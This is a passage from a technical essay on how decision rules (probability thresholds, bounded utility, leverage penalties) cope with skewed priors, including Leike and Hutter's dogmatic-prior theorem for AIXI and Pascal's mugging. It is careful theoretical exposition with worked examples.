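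A threshold can also fail even when the bad hypothesis remains very improbable under the skewed prior. Suppose the bad hypothesis should have a weight of 10^−12 and the agent ignores anything below 10^−9. If a change of description language makes the hypothesis ten bits shorter, its weight rises to 1.024 × 10^−9, just above the threshold.

At that weight, the hypothesis only matters if the stakes are enormous. Suppose that changing is 10 billion units of utility worse than staying if the bad hypothesis is true, and 0.5 better if it is false. At the correct weight, the possible loss reduces the expected utility of changing by 0.01, so the agent should change. At the inflated weight, the reduction is 10.24, so the agent stays. The threshold was meant to exclude hypotheses like this one, but a fairly small error in the prior has raised its probability above the threshold.

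Tail discounting does slightly better. The agent trims 10^−9 of probability from the worst outcomes, which leaves the loss with a probability of 2.4 × 10^−11. The loss then counts for about 0.24, and the agent still changes. But one more bit of error doubles the inflated probability, so the loss counts for more than 10 even after trimming, and the agent stays.

The rule does work if the inflated weight is still below the threshold. If the hypothesis deserves a weight of 10^−15, a ten-bit error raises it to about 10^−12. The agent ignores the hypothesis and changes, however large the threatened loss. An agent with the same faulty prior that maximized expected utility without a threshold would stay once the loss exceeded about 490 billion. The threshold protects the agent from the mistake in its prior without anyone having to notice it.

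The rule still excludes a hypothesis whose prior is too high if the error is smaller than the gap between the weight the hypothesis deserves and the threshold. If the hypothesis deserves 10^−15 and the threshold is 10^−9, the gap is a factor of a million, so the rule works with a 19-bit error but not a 20-bit one. With Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, a hypothesis that deserves 10^−12 would stay below the threshold even after a 26-bit error. With Monton's, the same hypothesis is above the threshold before any error occurs. Mark Xu thinks simulators might save 30 to 40 bits, which would raise 10^−12 to between 0.001 and one half, above even Buffon's threshold.

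An agent worried about errors in its prior might therefore want a high threshold, but a higher threshold excludes more true hypotheses as well as more false ones.

### When a threshold deletes the truth

Suppose the prior is so skewed that it gives the bad hypothesis a probability of 1 − 10^−8 and the ordinary hypothesis, which is true, only 10^−8. This time, changing is worse than staying by only 10^−10 if the bad hypothesis is true, and better by 0.5 if the ordinary hypothesis is true.

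| | Bad hypothesis | Ordinary hypothesis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 − 10^−8 | 10^−8 | 1 |
| Advantage of changing if true | −10^−10 | 0.5 | |
| Contribution to expected utility | about −10^−10 | 5 × 10^−9 | about 4.9 × 10^−9 |
| Contribution with a threshold of 10^−6 | −10^−10 | 0 | −10^−10 |

An agent that maximizes expected utility changes because the total is positive. Its prior is almost as wrong as a prior can be without excluding the truth, but it makes the right choice because it would lose so little by changing if the hypothesis it overrates were true. An agent with a threshold of 10^−6 ignores the ordinary hypothesis and stays to avoid a loss of 10^−10. Since the ordinary hypothesis is true, it ends up 0.5 worse off than if it had changed.

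All three versions of the rule give this result, because the gain of 0.5 is an improbable outcome, occurs in an improbable state, and lies in the right tail. The tiebreaker does not change the result, because a difference of 10^−10 is not a tie. Monton's threshold would not exclude the ordinary hypothesis here, but it would in an example with a sufficiently skewed prior and correspondingly larger stakes.

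The example is contrived, but an overconfident person deciding whether to take a precaution with almost no downside is in much the same position. The precaution would help a great deal if they were wrong, so maximizing expected utility favors taking it even though they think they are almost certainly right. A threshold rule can treat the small probability they assign to being wrong as zero, which removes the reason to take the precaution.

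Rethink Priorities discusses a similar objection from the philosopher Richard Chappell that doesn't involve a skewed prior. In his example, an asteroid is about to end all life on Earth, and a billion people could each fire a moderately expensive missile with a 1 in a billion chance of deflecting it. If they all fire, and the missiles succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is about 63%. But if everyone ignores probabilities below 1 in 100 million, nobody fires.

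A defender of thresholds can reply that the people should assess their choices together. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* takes a similar approach to seatbelts. The risk on a single drive may be tiny, but the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash are about 1 in 100, so a driver can treat wearing a seatbelt as a policy that reduces the lifetime risk.

This reply doesn't help the agent that has ignored the true hypothesis, because every repetition of its choice depends on that same hypothesis, whereas a billion missiles give a billion independent chances of success. If the agent faces the choice a billion times, its probability that changing ever helps is still 10^−8. Kosonen makes the same point about Pascal's mugging. Even if a vast number of people pay the mugger, the probability that any of them gets the reward stays small, because all their rewards depend on whether he has magic powers.

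### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A very small probability is usually the result of a calculation, and the calculation may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examine what this means for scientific reports on catastrophic risks. If a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is really the probability given that the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then

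P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a flawed argument would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion event.

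A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also examine a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. The analysis put the probability of producing a dangerous form of matter at less than 2 × 10^−9 per year of operation. Its argument needs about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step adds up to about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

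An agent therefore has to be careful about which probability it compares with its threshold. If the threshold is 10^−7, the report's one in a billion is below it, but the corrected figure of one in a million is not. The smaller the reported probability, the less it means by itself. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^−40 that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. That figure is below every threshold mentioned so far, but nobody should be that confident in the reasoning behind it.

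Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that, without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that readers should take safety reports at face value, the remaining 10% would raise the one-in-a-billion risk estimate to about one in ten million.

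The formula also applies to very high probabilities. Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument lowers an extremely high estimate just as it raises an extremely low one. The agent described earlier, which gives the bad hypothesis a weight of 1 − 10^−8, might admit a 1 in 1,000 chance that the reasoning behind its prior is flawed, in which case it would give each hypothesis one half. The ordinary hypothesis's weight would then rise from 10^−8 to about 0.0005, well above the threshold of 10^−6, so the agent would stop ignoring that hypothesis and its behavior would change.

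The same correction does little for an agent that gives the bad hypothesis 0.7, since a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw lowers that weight only to 0.6998. The agent changes its decision only if the weight falls below 0.625, which would take a 37.5% chance of a flaw, or about 11% if it would give the bad hypothesis only 0.001 in that case. Those are large doubts about one's own reasoning, though perhaps reasonable for someone who knows the prior depended on an arbitrary choice. The agent also has to estimate what it should believe if its reasoning is flawed, which Ord and colleagues consider the hardest part of the formula to estimate. Here that means the agent needs a second prior, which could be skewed as well.

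### Probabilities the evidence can't resolve

The most promising defence of ignoring small probabilities starts from this kind of uncertainty. In the essay for Rethink Priorities, the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck distinguishes known chances, such as the probability that a fair coin will land tails 50 times in a row, from uncertainty about how the world works, such as whether the mugger has magic powers. Either can produce a small probability. She leaves open whether anyone should ignore small known chances, but argues that it can be reasonable to ignore a small probability when our evidence is too coarse to determine it precisely.

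She compares evidence to a microscope, which can't separate two objects that are too close together. A weather forecaster may be able to tell a 10% chance of rain from a 30% chance, but not 11% from 12%. If the evidence doesn't distinguish between the probabilities in a range, an agent may treat them as the same when making a decision, and so might treat a probability of 0.00001 as 0.

Monton makes a related point, calling very small probabilities amorphous. Suppose you think there is a 1 in a billion chance that a mugger will pay you a billion dollars for your wallet. There is also some chance that if you refuse, a second mugger will come along and offer two billion. If that chance is above 1 in 2 billion, you should keep the wallet; if it is below, you should hand it over. Nobody has evidence that could show whether the chance is above or below that threshold. Monton would rather ignore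 both possibilities than let an important decision depend on an adjustment too small for anyone to justify.

This version of the rule is less arbitrary than a fixed threshold because the quality of the evidence sets the cutoff. It also offers a reason for the cutoff. Below it, expected utility may still be the right standard, but the agent doesn't know enough to apply it. Clatterbuck admits that some arbitrariness remains, since someone has to decide how poor the evidence must be before the agent may round down.

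She also thinks the asteroid case casts the most doubt on her view. If all we know is that a missile's chance of success lies between zero and 1 in 900 million, ignoring that chance seems reckless. She answers that an agent may choose which probability in the range to act on, and that practical considerations can guide the choice. Wasting money on a missile is a much smaller mistake than letting the asteroid hit, so the agent should act on a higher figure. She finds rounding down more reasonable when every option risks a serious mistake, for example if terrorists might steal the missile and use it to steer an asteroid towards Earth.

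Unlike the other versions, this one could in principle apply to a large weight. Clatterbuck says that agents can round any probability, not only a small one, so 0.50001 may become 0.5. She also borrows the philosopher James Joyce's distinction between the balance of the evidence (how strongly it favours a hypothesis) and its weight (how much evidence there is). Joyce's "weight" is not the weight a prior gives a hypothesis. For example, an agent can believe something to degree 0.7 after a thousand observations or after none.

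Even if the 0.7 in the stay-or-change example comes from an arbitrary choice of language, and so rests on no evidence, the agent has no good reason to round it down to 0 and ignore the bad hypothesis. When the evidence can't distinguish 0.00001 from 0, rounding down changes the probability very little. But the agent stays at all values near 0.7, such as 0.69 and 0.71. If the evidence were too poor to distinguish 0.7 from 0, it presumably couldn't distinguish the ordinary hypothesis's 0.3 from 0 either, so the agent could just as well ignore that hypothesis.

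The rule can still leave the decision open. The tipping point is 0.625, so an uncertainty of more than 0.075 either way allows both choices. An agent whose evidence can't separate 0.6 from 0.8 may act on either figure. It could then reason as Clatterbuck does about the asteroid. Staying by mistake loses 0.5, while changing by mistake loses 0.3, which is a reason to act on the lower weight and change.

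That is the right choice if the ordinary hypothesis is true, and no fixed threshold could have produced it. But the agent has to recognize how little evidence supports the 0.7, and it can't learn this from a complexity prior, which assigns an exact weight to every hypothesis whether or not there is evidence for it. The outcome also depends on the loss from each mistake rather than on anything the agent has learned about the bad hypothesis. If the loss from changing by mistake were 0.8 instead of 0.3, the agent would stay by the same reasoning.

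## Limits on utility

A ceiling and a floor on utility limit how much an agent can lose by acting on a bad prior, though they don't correct the prior itself. If the prior is only slightly wrong, the expected loss is small, however large the gains or losses its hypotheses describe. The prior in the stay-or-change example is too far off for this to help. Leike and Hutter proved that the problem is general. Even if an agent's rewards always stay between 0 and 1, for almost any fixed rule, good or bad, some prior will make the agent follow that rule and never try anything else.

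### What a bound guarantees

The guarantee depends on how far apart two priors are. Total variation distance measures this as the largest difference between the probabilities they give the same event. If one forecaster puts the chance of rain at 30% and another puts it at 40%, their forecasts are 0.1 apart. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical, and 1 if one is certain of something the other rules out.

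Suppose every utility lies between 0 and M, and the agent's prior is a distance d from the reference prior. If the agent picks the act that looks best on its own prior, then by the reference prior it loses at most 2Md compared with the best act available.

The proof starts with a single act. Call the reference prior P and the agent's prior Q, and write EU_P and EU_Q for the expected utilities they give. For any act A,

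EU_P(A) − EU_Q(A) = Σ [P(h) − Q(h)] × U(A, h), where the sum runs over the hypotheses h.

A term can be positive only if P gives the hypothesis more weight than Q does. The extra weight over all such hypotheses adds up to d, and no utility exceeds M, so these terms add up to at most Md. The other terms are zero or negative, so the difference is at most Md. Swapping P and Q shows that it is at least −Md.

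Now let A be the best act according to P, and let B be the act the agent chooses because it is best according to Q. Then

EU_P(A) ≤ EU_Q(A) + Md ≤ EU_Q(B) + Md ≤ EU_P(B) + 2Md.

The middle inequality holds because the agent thinks B is at least as good as A. The other two come from applying the result for a single act to A and to B. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives that result as a lemma for quantities between 0 and 1 and uses it to compare how well policies do in different environments.

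In general, 2Md is the best guarantee available. Suppose an agent thinks two hypotheses equally likely. One act yields utility 1 if the first hypothesis is true and 0 otherwise, and the other act does the reverse. The agent has no preference, so it may pick the second act. If the reference prior gives the first hypothesis 0.6, the two priors are 0.1 apart. Under the reference prior, the second act has expected utility 0.4 and the first has 0.6, so the agent loses 0.2, which equals 2Md with M = 1 and d = 0.1.

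A bound on utility can work in a case where a probability threshold fails. In the earlier example, a ten-bit error raised a hypothesis's weight from 10^−12 to just over 10^−9, above the agent's threshold, and a threatened loss of 10 billion then kept the agent from changing. That error moves the prior by a distance of only about 10^−9, so if no two outcomes can differ in utility by more than 100, the threat lowers the expected utility of changing by at most about 10^−7. This is far less than the gain of 0.5, and the agent changes as it should.

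The limits have to be fairly tight, though. If they are wide enough to allow a loss of 10 billion, the guarantee permits an expected loss of about 20, while the agent in that example actually lost 0.49.

No guarantee of this kind is possible without a bound on utility. Suppose the reference prior gives some hypothesis a weight of 2 in a million and the agent gives it 1 in a million. The agent can take 1.5 million units of utility for certain, or a gamble that yields a trillion if the hypothesis is true and nothing otherwise. It values the gamble at 1 million, so it takes the certain option. By the reference prior the gamble is worth 2 million, so the agent loses half a million in expectation. If both amounts are a million times larger, it loses a million times as much, although the distance between the priors is still one in a million.

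Bounding utility also has problems unrelated to skewed priors, including the timidity that Beckstead and Thomas describe. Kosonen shows that if the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's well-being, an agent with bounded utility will sometimes prefer a prospect that is better for no one and worse for some.

### An error too large for the guarantee

In the stay-or-change example, the reference prior gives the bad hypothesis a weight of 0.001 and the skewed prior gives it 0.7, a difference of 0.699. With utilities between 0 and 1, the guarantee limits the agent's loss to 2 × 0.699, or 1.398. This is true but useless, because the loss can't exceed 1 anyway. Under the reference prior, staying is worth 0.3 and changing is worth 0.7992, so the agent loses 0.4992 by staying.

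The guarantee is informative only if the total variation distance is below one half. It works for errors in tiny weights because this distance measures differences between probabilities, not ratios. Raising a weight from 10^−12 to 10^−9 multiplies it by a thousand but barely changes the distance. Raising a weight from 0.001 to 0.7 multiplies it by only 700 but produces a distance of about 0.7, out of a maximum of 1.

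Tighter limits don't solve this. Dividing every utility by ten also divides the calculated loss by ten, but the agent makes the same choice and ends up in the same situation.

A ceiling that works by making utility level off can even make things worse, because it shrinks the gain from a successful change more than it shrinks the value of what the agent already has. Suppose the numbers in the example are amounts of good, and an amount x has utility x/(1 + x), which never reaches 1. Staying then has a utility of about 0.231, and a successful change has about 0.444. With the original utilities, the agent stayed only if the bad hypothesis had a weight above 0.625. Now it stays at any weight above about 0.48, so an agent that thinks the two hypotheses are equally likely stays when it would previously have changed.

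A floor helps when the loss threatened under the bad hypothesis is enormously worse than anything else at stake. In this example, the threatened loss is only 0.3.

### AIXI, an ideal agent with bounded rewards

Leike and Hutter's theorem bears on whether the example fails only because it is so small, with two acts, two hypotheses and a single choice. The theorem is about AIXI, a far more capable agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI is a mathematical idealization of a Bayesian agent that learns by trial and error. No computer could run it, but theorists use it as a standard for what perfect reasoning might achieve.

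At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its history is the record of everything so far. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible history, and an environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history and action.

AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in. It starts with a universal prior, which gives positive weight to every environment in a very large class, including all computable ones, and more weight to those with shorter descriptions. The weighted average of the environments' predictions is a mixture called ξ (the Greek letter xi). The value of a policy is its expected total reward, with later rewards discounted so that the value lies between 0 and 1. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value according to ξ.

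Bounded rewards, discounting, and a finite number of possible actions, observations and rewards together ensure that a best policy always exists. They rule out De Blanc's problem, in which every policy has an undefined expected utility. The bound also prevents a mugger from offering AIXI more than 1.

### The dogmatic prior

According to the theorem, for any computable policy π, however foolish, and any small ε > 0, there is a universal prior under which AIXI's only optimal action is the one π prescribes. This holds at every point where the agent has followed π so far and the value of continuing with π, under ξ, is more than ε.

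The proof builds a world, ν (nu), that punishes departures. As long as the agent follows π, ν produces observations and rewards with exactly the probabilities that ξ gives them. The first time the agent does anything else, ν pays 0 for that step and for every step afterwards. The new prior mixes this world with the ordinary mixture:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

The two weights add up to (1 + ε)/2, which is less than 1, as the definition of a universal prior allows. Dividing by the total gives ν a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and ξ a weight of ε/(1 + ε). Each environment in ξ keeps a positive share of its original weight, so none is excluded.

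Next, suppose the agent has followed π and has seen some history h. By Bayes' rule, the weight of ν is now

½ν(h) / [½ν(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h)],

where ν(h) and ξ(h) are the probabilities that each gave to what the agent saw. These are equal, since ν copies ξ for as long as the agent follows π. They cancel, and the weight is still 1/(1 + ε). It would be the same after a million steps.

It remains to compare the agent's options. If the agent continues with π, then ν and ξ agree about what will happen, so the value is whatever ξ says it is, which is more than ε by assumption. If the agent departs, it gets 0 if ν is right and at most 1 if ξ is right:

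value of departing ≤ [1/(1 + ε)] × 0 + [ε/(1 + ε)] × 1 = ε/(1 + ε) < ε.

Leaving the policy is therefore always worse than staying with it. The agent leaves only if its prospects under the policy are already so poor that it has almost nothing to lose.

With ε = 0.01, the punishing world has a weight of about 0.99, and departing from the policy is worth at most about 0.0099. An agent whose policy earns an average reward of 0.02 will therefore keep following it, even if any other action would in fact bring a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and will get a fiftieth of what it could have had. The new prior can produce this result by dividing the weight of each ordinary environment by only about 101.

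| ε | Weight of the punishing world | Most that departing can be worth | Extra bits an ordinary program needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/7 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.091 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 7 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 10 |

The top row matches the stay-or-change example, where the bad hypothesis has a weight of 0.7. Even if a successful change had the maximum utility of 1 instead of 0.8, the expected utility of changing would be only 0.3, the same as staying.

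The 2Md guarantee does not help against this prior either. Suppose ξ gives a probability of 0.001 to the event that departing from π brings zero reward forever. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic prior gives that event a probability of about 0.99. The distance between the two priors is therefore at least 0.989, so the guarantee only limits the loss to nearly twice the whole range. The two priors assign the same probabilities to what happens while the agent follows π and differ only about actions it never takes.

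The proof depends on the upper limit on rewards. If rewards could go up to 1,000, the ordinary mixture might include the possibility of a reward that large, and departing could then be worth as much as 9.9, enough to make the agent depart. With rewards of at most 1, no possible reward for departing can outweigh a punishment with a weight of 0.99. Removing both the upper and lower limits wouldn't free the agent, though, because a punishing world could then give rewards far below 0.

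In his thesis, Leike proves the result by giving every environment a twin instead of adding one punishing world. Each twin behaves identically to its original while the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever once the agent departs from π. The twins share a weight of 1 − ε, and the originals share ε. Whatever the agent learns while following π applies equally to an environment and its twin, so it can learn a lot about its surroundings without becoming any more willing to depart. This version also removes the original proof's requirement that the class of environments include the mixture ξ.

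### Slot machines, predictions and intelligence scores

Theorists often test learning agents on bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. A good agent tries the arms and settles on the best. With a dogmatic prior, AIXI can get stuck on any arm that pays something on average. If ε is 0.01, it might forever pull an arm that pays out one time in 50, even though another arm pays out nine times in ten. It can get stuck the same way in any loop of actions that brings some reward.

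In prediction tasks, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI do worse than random guessing. Suppose the agent has to guess the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s and gets a reward of 1 for each correct guess. A policy that gets every third digit right and the others wrong earns an average of 1/3 per guess. AIXI with a prior dogmatic about that policy will also average 1/3, while guessing by coin toss averages 1/2.

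Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy and any margin, however small, some universal prior makes AIXI perform within that margin of the policy in every environment. If the agent has a finite lifetime, every policy, computable or not, is the uniquely best one under some universal prior.

This is a problem for the measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed, which scores an agent by the reward it can expect across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same prior as the test. But if AIXI's prior is dogmatic about a policy that scores close to the minimum, AIXI also scores close to the minimum.

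The test used to score an agent can be as skewed as the agent's prior. Leike and Hutter keep AIXI's prior fixed and find its first action. They then define a test that puts nearly all its weight on an environment where that action gives a reward of 0 forever and any other first action gives 1 forever. AIXI scores close to 0 on this test, while any policy that starts with a different action scores close to 1. On another test, a policy of doing nothing gets nearly the highest score.

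A standard that didn't depend on a prior would help, and Pareto optimality is one candidate. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI meets this standard with any universal prior, which seems to count in favor of the dogmatic version.

Every policy, however bad, is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment in the class and better in some. Suppose another policy did. The two policies must choose different actions at some point, and the class contains an environment that leads to that point and then gives reward 1 forever for the first policy's action and 0 forever for the other's. The first policy does better in that environment, which contradicts the assumption.

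Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory because its performance depends on the choice of prior. In 2005, Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal. Leike quotes this in his thesis and replies that AIXI has no remaining optimality results that are both non-trivial and independent of the prior.

### When the threat stops working

The theorem has limits, and each depends on how much the agent stands to lose by departing.

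In the prediction task, AIXI succeeds if it cares only about its next reward. Leike and Hutter remark that such an agent is too hedonistic for any threat of hell to deter it. The condition in the theorem helps to explain why. An agent that looks far ahead values the bad prediction policy at about 1/3, well above ε, but an agent with a horizon of one step values it only by the next guess. When the ordinary mixture assigns a high probability to that guess being wrong, the value of continuing falls to nearly 0, so the agent loses almost nothing by guessing differently. If it then gets a reward, it has refuted the punishing world, where the reward would have been 0.

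The other exception is for environments where no mistake is permanent. In a Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's action. The process is ergodic if the agent always returns to where it started, whatever it does in between. Suppose an agent considers only ergodic processes, and its effective horizon (the number of future steps that account for nearly all of the discounted reward) grows without limit. Then the Bayesian policy eventually does as well as possible, whatever weights the agent started with.

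The stay-or-change example shows why permanence matters. Suppose that under the bad hypothesis, changing brings 0 for one period, after which the agent can return to its old way and get 0.3. Over two periods, staying brings 0.6, while trying a change brings 1.6 if the ordinary hypothesis is true and 0.3 if the bad one is. With a weight of 0.7 on the bad hypothesis, trying a change has an expected value of 0.3 × 1.6 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.69. This is more than 0.6, so the agent now changes even though its prior is as skewed as before.

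Leike points out that this exception requires every process in the agent's mixture to be ergodic, not just the real world. AIXI could be in a world where every mistake can be undone and still never depart from its policy, because its prior includes worlds where some mistakes can't be undone.

Excluding those worlds from the prior would make it wrong in the opposite direction. Some real mistakes are permanent, and an agent that is certain it can recover from anything has no reason to stay away from the edge of a cliff. No evidence could correct this prior, because it gives permanent mistakes zero probability.

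### Whether the prior is unnatural

Leike and Hutter prove that some universal priors are dogmatic, but they call such a prior unnatural, and one could object that nobody would use it. Their theorem leaves open whether the priors people would actually choose are similar.

An ordinary complexity prior may be less lopsided, because a world that punishes the agent for leaving a policy and a world that punishes it for following the same policy should have descriptions of similar length. It would then give the two worlds similar weights, and the two threats would largely cancel. The dogmatic prior raises the weight of only one of these worlds. This is a plausibility argument, and a difference of a few bits in length would make one threat outweigh the other.

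One test mentioned earlier is whether a little extra code is enough to translate programs between a prior's language and some ordinary language, in both directions. Leike and Hutter work out how much code this would take for the universal machines (idealized computers that can run any program) behind their priors.

For the dogmatic prior, an ordinary program needs only 7 extra bits on the bad machine when ε is 0.01, whatever the policy. A ban on machines that make ordinary programs much longer would therefore not exclude the bad machine.

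Running the bad machine's programs on the ordinary machine takes more bits than the reverse. We need descriptions of the ordinary machine itself, ε and the policy π, plus a constant number of bits. If π takes a million bits to write down, a limit on this total would exclude the bad machine. But a policy like "do nothing" or "always pull the first lever" has a very short description, so a dogma about it is much harder to exclude.

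Another of Leike and Hutter's constructions, the indifference prior, is easier to rule out. It makes every action look equally good to an agent with a lifetime of m steps. The machine behind it reads m extra bits at the start of each program and uses them to scramble the agent's actions. All the scramblings get the same weight, so no action has an advantage. But this makes every ordinary program m bits longer. For a lifetime of a million steps, that is a million bits, compared with 7 for the dogmatic prior.

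Short translations don't guarantee good behavior either. Leike's thesis describes a machine that gives the same outputs as an ordinary one and runs ordinary programs with no extra bits. It is designed to break a computable approximation to AIXI, which only uses a program if it can prove that the program never overestimates its reward. Before each run, the machine spends some time on a calculation that would produce an impossibly high estimate if it ever finished. The calculation never finishes, but the approximation's system of arithmetic can't prove that, so no program passes the check and the approximation has none to choose from. A limit on code length would miss this problem too, although its cause isn't a skewed weight.

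Any such limit also needs a standard machine to measure from, and, as explained earlier, nobody has found a neutral way to choose one.

Later work has accepted the result. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), including Hutter, extend the theory of AIXI to agents that treat themselves as part of the world they are predicting. They give the dogmatic prior as a notable reason why AIXI doesn't, in general, eventually act optimally in any computable environment, as had been conjectured. In a footnote, they add that a suitable choice of machine makes Solomonoff's own prior dogmatic. They say that extra exploration can ease the problem, which changes how the agent acts but not how it values outcomes.

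*From AGI to ASI* (2026) correctly states that AIXI doesn't earn the highest reward in every environment, but that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior. The same is true of an AIXI with the dogmatic prior. Under that prior, pulling the worst arm of the slot machine forever maximizes the agent's expected reward.

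## Penalties on hypotheses that promise great influence

Unlike a limit on utility, a leverage penalty changes the agent's prior, but it can't correct every skew. It only divides a hypothesis's weight by the number of people the agent could affect if the hypothesis were true, so it doesn't help when the prior overrates a hypothesis under which the agent affects only itself. When that number is large enough, the penalty also skews the prior against the hypothesis so strongly that no evidence a person could collect would reverse it.

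### Why great influence should be rare

The economist Robin Hanson proposed the reasoning behind the penalty in the comments on *Pascal's Mugging*. Other readers had suggested giving a low prior to any state of the world in which huge numbers of people get hurt. Hanson thought it more promising to assume that such states have little to do with what a random person claims to be able to cause. Yudkowsky then saw that this might work because, if 3↑↑↑↑3 people exist, they can't all have sole control over one another's lives, so nearly all of them must be subject to somebody else's decision.

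Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) named the penalty and quantified Hanson's idea. Suppose that at most ten people can count as solely responsible for any one event, and that at most ten events can settle a person's fate. Each person's fate then depends on at most 100 deciders, so a world of T people contains at most 100T pairs of a decider and someone affected. An agent who decides the fate of X people is in X of those pairs, so there can be at most 100T/X such agents. A person picked at random therefore has at most a 100/X chance of being one.

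The tens are arbitrary, and only the X matters much. The argument makes it very unlikely that you are the person in charge of a vast population, if one exists, without making the population itself improbable.

### What the penalty cancels

Let c be the weight a hypothesis would have without the penalty, for instance under a complexity prior. Let N be the number of people the agent could affect if the hypothesis were true, and u the benefit to each. Leaving out constants such as the 100,

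contribution to expected utility = (c/N) × (N × u) = c × u.

N cancels out, so if the mugger's story has a weight of 10^−9 before the penalty, his offer is worth a billionth of a life whether he names a thousand people or 3↑↑↑↑3.

The c has to stay in the formula. Yudkowsky imagines someone who gives the mugger's offer a probability of exactly 1/N and so expects to save one life for five dollars. He asks the mugger to save a 500th as many people for a penny instead. The mugger agrees, and the probability rises 500-fold because the number is smaller, so the man now expects to save one life for a cent. Worse, if every possible N gets a probability of 1/N, each adds 1 to the expected utility and the total is infinite. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with a complexity prior, whose weights add up to no more than 1.

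*More on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior* argues that even the combination doesn't make expected utility converge. The penalty applies to people the agent can affect, and its rationale doesn't imply that the expected size of the whole population is finite. If each person adds the same amount of utility, the total may have no definite value, and cancelling the parts that look equal is as invalid as grouping 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … into pairs to get a sum of 0. An agent that only compares two acts could reply that it may leave out everyone whom neither act affects. That seems a fair reply for the choice at hand, but it doesn't establish how good either act is.

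Now suppose the prior overstates the hypothesis by a factor k, so that c becomes kc. The contribution becomes

(kc/N) × (N × u) = k × c × u.

Suppose a stranger asks for a donation that the donor values at a tenth of a life, and promises to save N people with it. If the penalty sets the probability that he will do so at c/N, then N cancels and the offer is worth c lives. If the correct value of c is 0.001, the donor should refuse. If a skewed prior sets c at 0.7, the donor pays. The penalty removes any advantage the stranger could get by naming a bigger number, but it doesn't correct the 700-fold error in the prior, which is large enough to reverse the decision.

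### What the count leaves out

The cancellation also requires the penalty and the payoff to count the same thing. In the thread under *Pascal's Mugging*, a commenter had the mugger threaten to create a factory farm with 3↑↑↑↑↑3 pigs. None of the pigs could have been the decider, so their number doesn't make it any more surprising that a particular person is. Yudkowsky's later version of the penalty counts points in a network of causes and effects instead of people, which would cover pigs. Bostrom's mugger offers all 1,000 quadrillion happy days to Pascal himself. Because that offer has only one beneficiary, a penalty that counts people doesn't offset it, and the penalty would have to count days of life instead.

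Another commenter pointed out that a complexity prior contains no such penalty. A short program can describe one decider and a vast number of victims who all know they are victims. Someone who can see that he isn't a victim can therefore infer that he would be the decider if the story were true. To restore the penalty, we would have to change the prior in a way that also commits us to the physicist Brandon Carter's Doomsday argument, according to which humanity will probably end fairly soon because otherwise we would be living surprisingly early in its history. Some people accept that argument, but it is a large commitment to make just to justify refusing to hand over five dollars.

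The penalty also runs into difficulty when the agent has copies. Imagine N copies of you, and a being who will approach one of them, offer no evidence, and kill the others unless that copy pays. The story guarantees that one copy will be approached, so this requires no coincidence. If you choose a single policy in advance for every copy, the policy affects about N lives and no factor of 1/N reduces its weight. If you decide only after being approached, the 1/N factor applies, because only one copy in N has that experience. Whether the penalty works here depends on whether a rational agent chooses policies or single acts, which decision theorists dispute.

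### A bad hypothesis that promises nothing special

In the stay-or-change example, an agent that changes will get 0 instead of 0.3 if the bad hypothesis is true. The choice affects only the agent, so N is 1 under both hypotheses and the penalty leaves their weights unchanged. The agent with the skewed prior still gives the bad hypothesis a weight of 0.7 and stays. If the choice affected a thousand people under both hypotheses, the penalty would divide both weights by a thousand, and their ratio would not change.

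The penalty alters a comparison only when the hypotheses differ in how much influence they give the agent, and then it can make the decision worse. Suppose that changing would benefit ten people by 0.5 each if the ordinary hypothesis is true, but would harm only the agent, by 0.3, if the bad hypothesis is true. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the expected gain is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 and the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the agent correctly changes despite its skewed prior. With N = 10, a penalty of 1/N cuts the ordinary hypothesis's weight to 0.03. The expected gain falls to 0.15, which is less than the expected loss of 0.21, so the agent doesn't change. Rescaling the weights wouldn't affect this result, because it multiplies the gain and the loss by the same amount.

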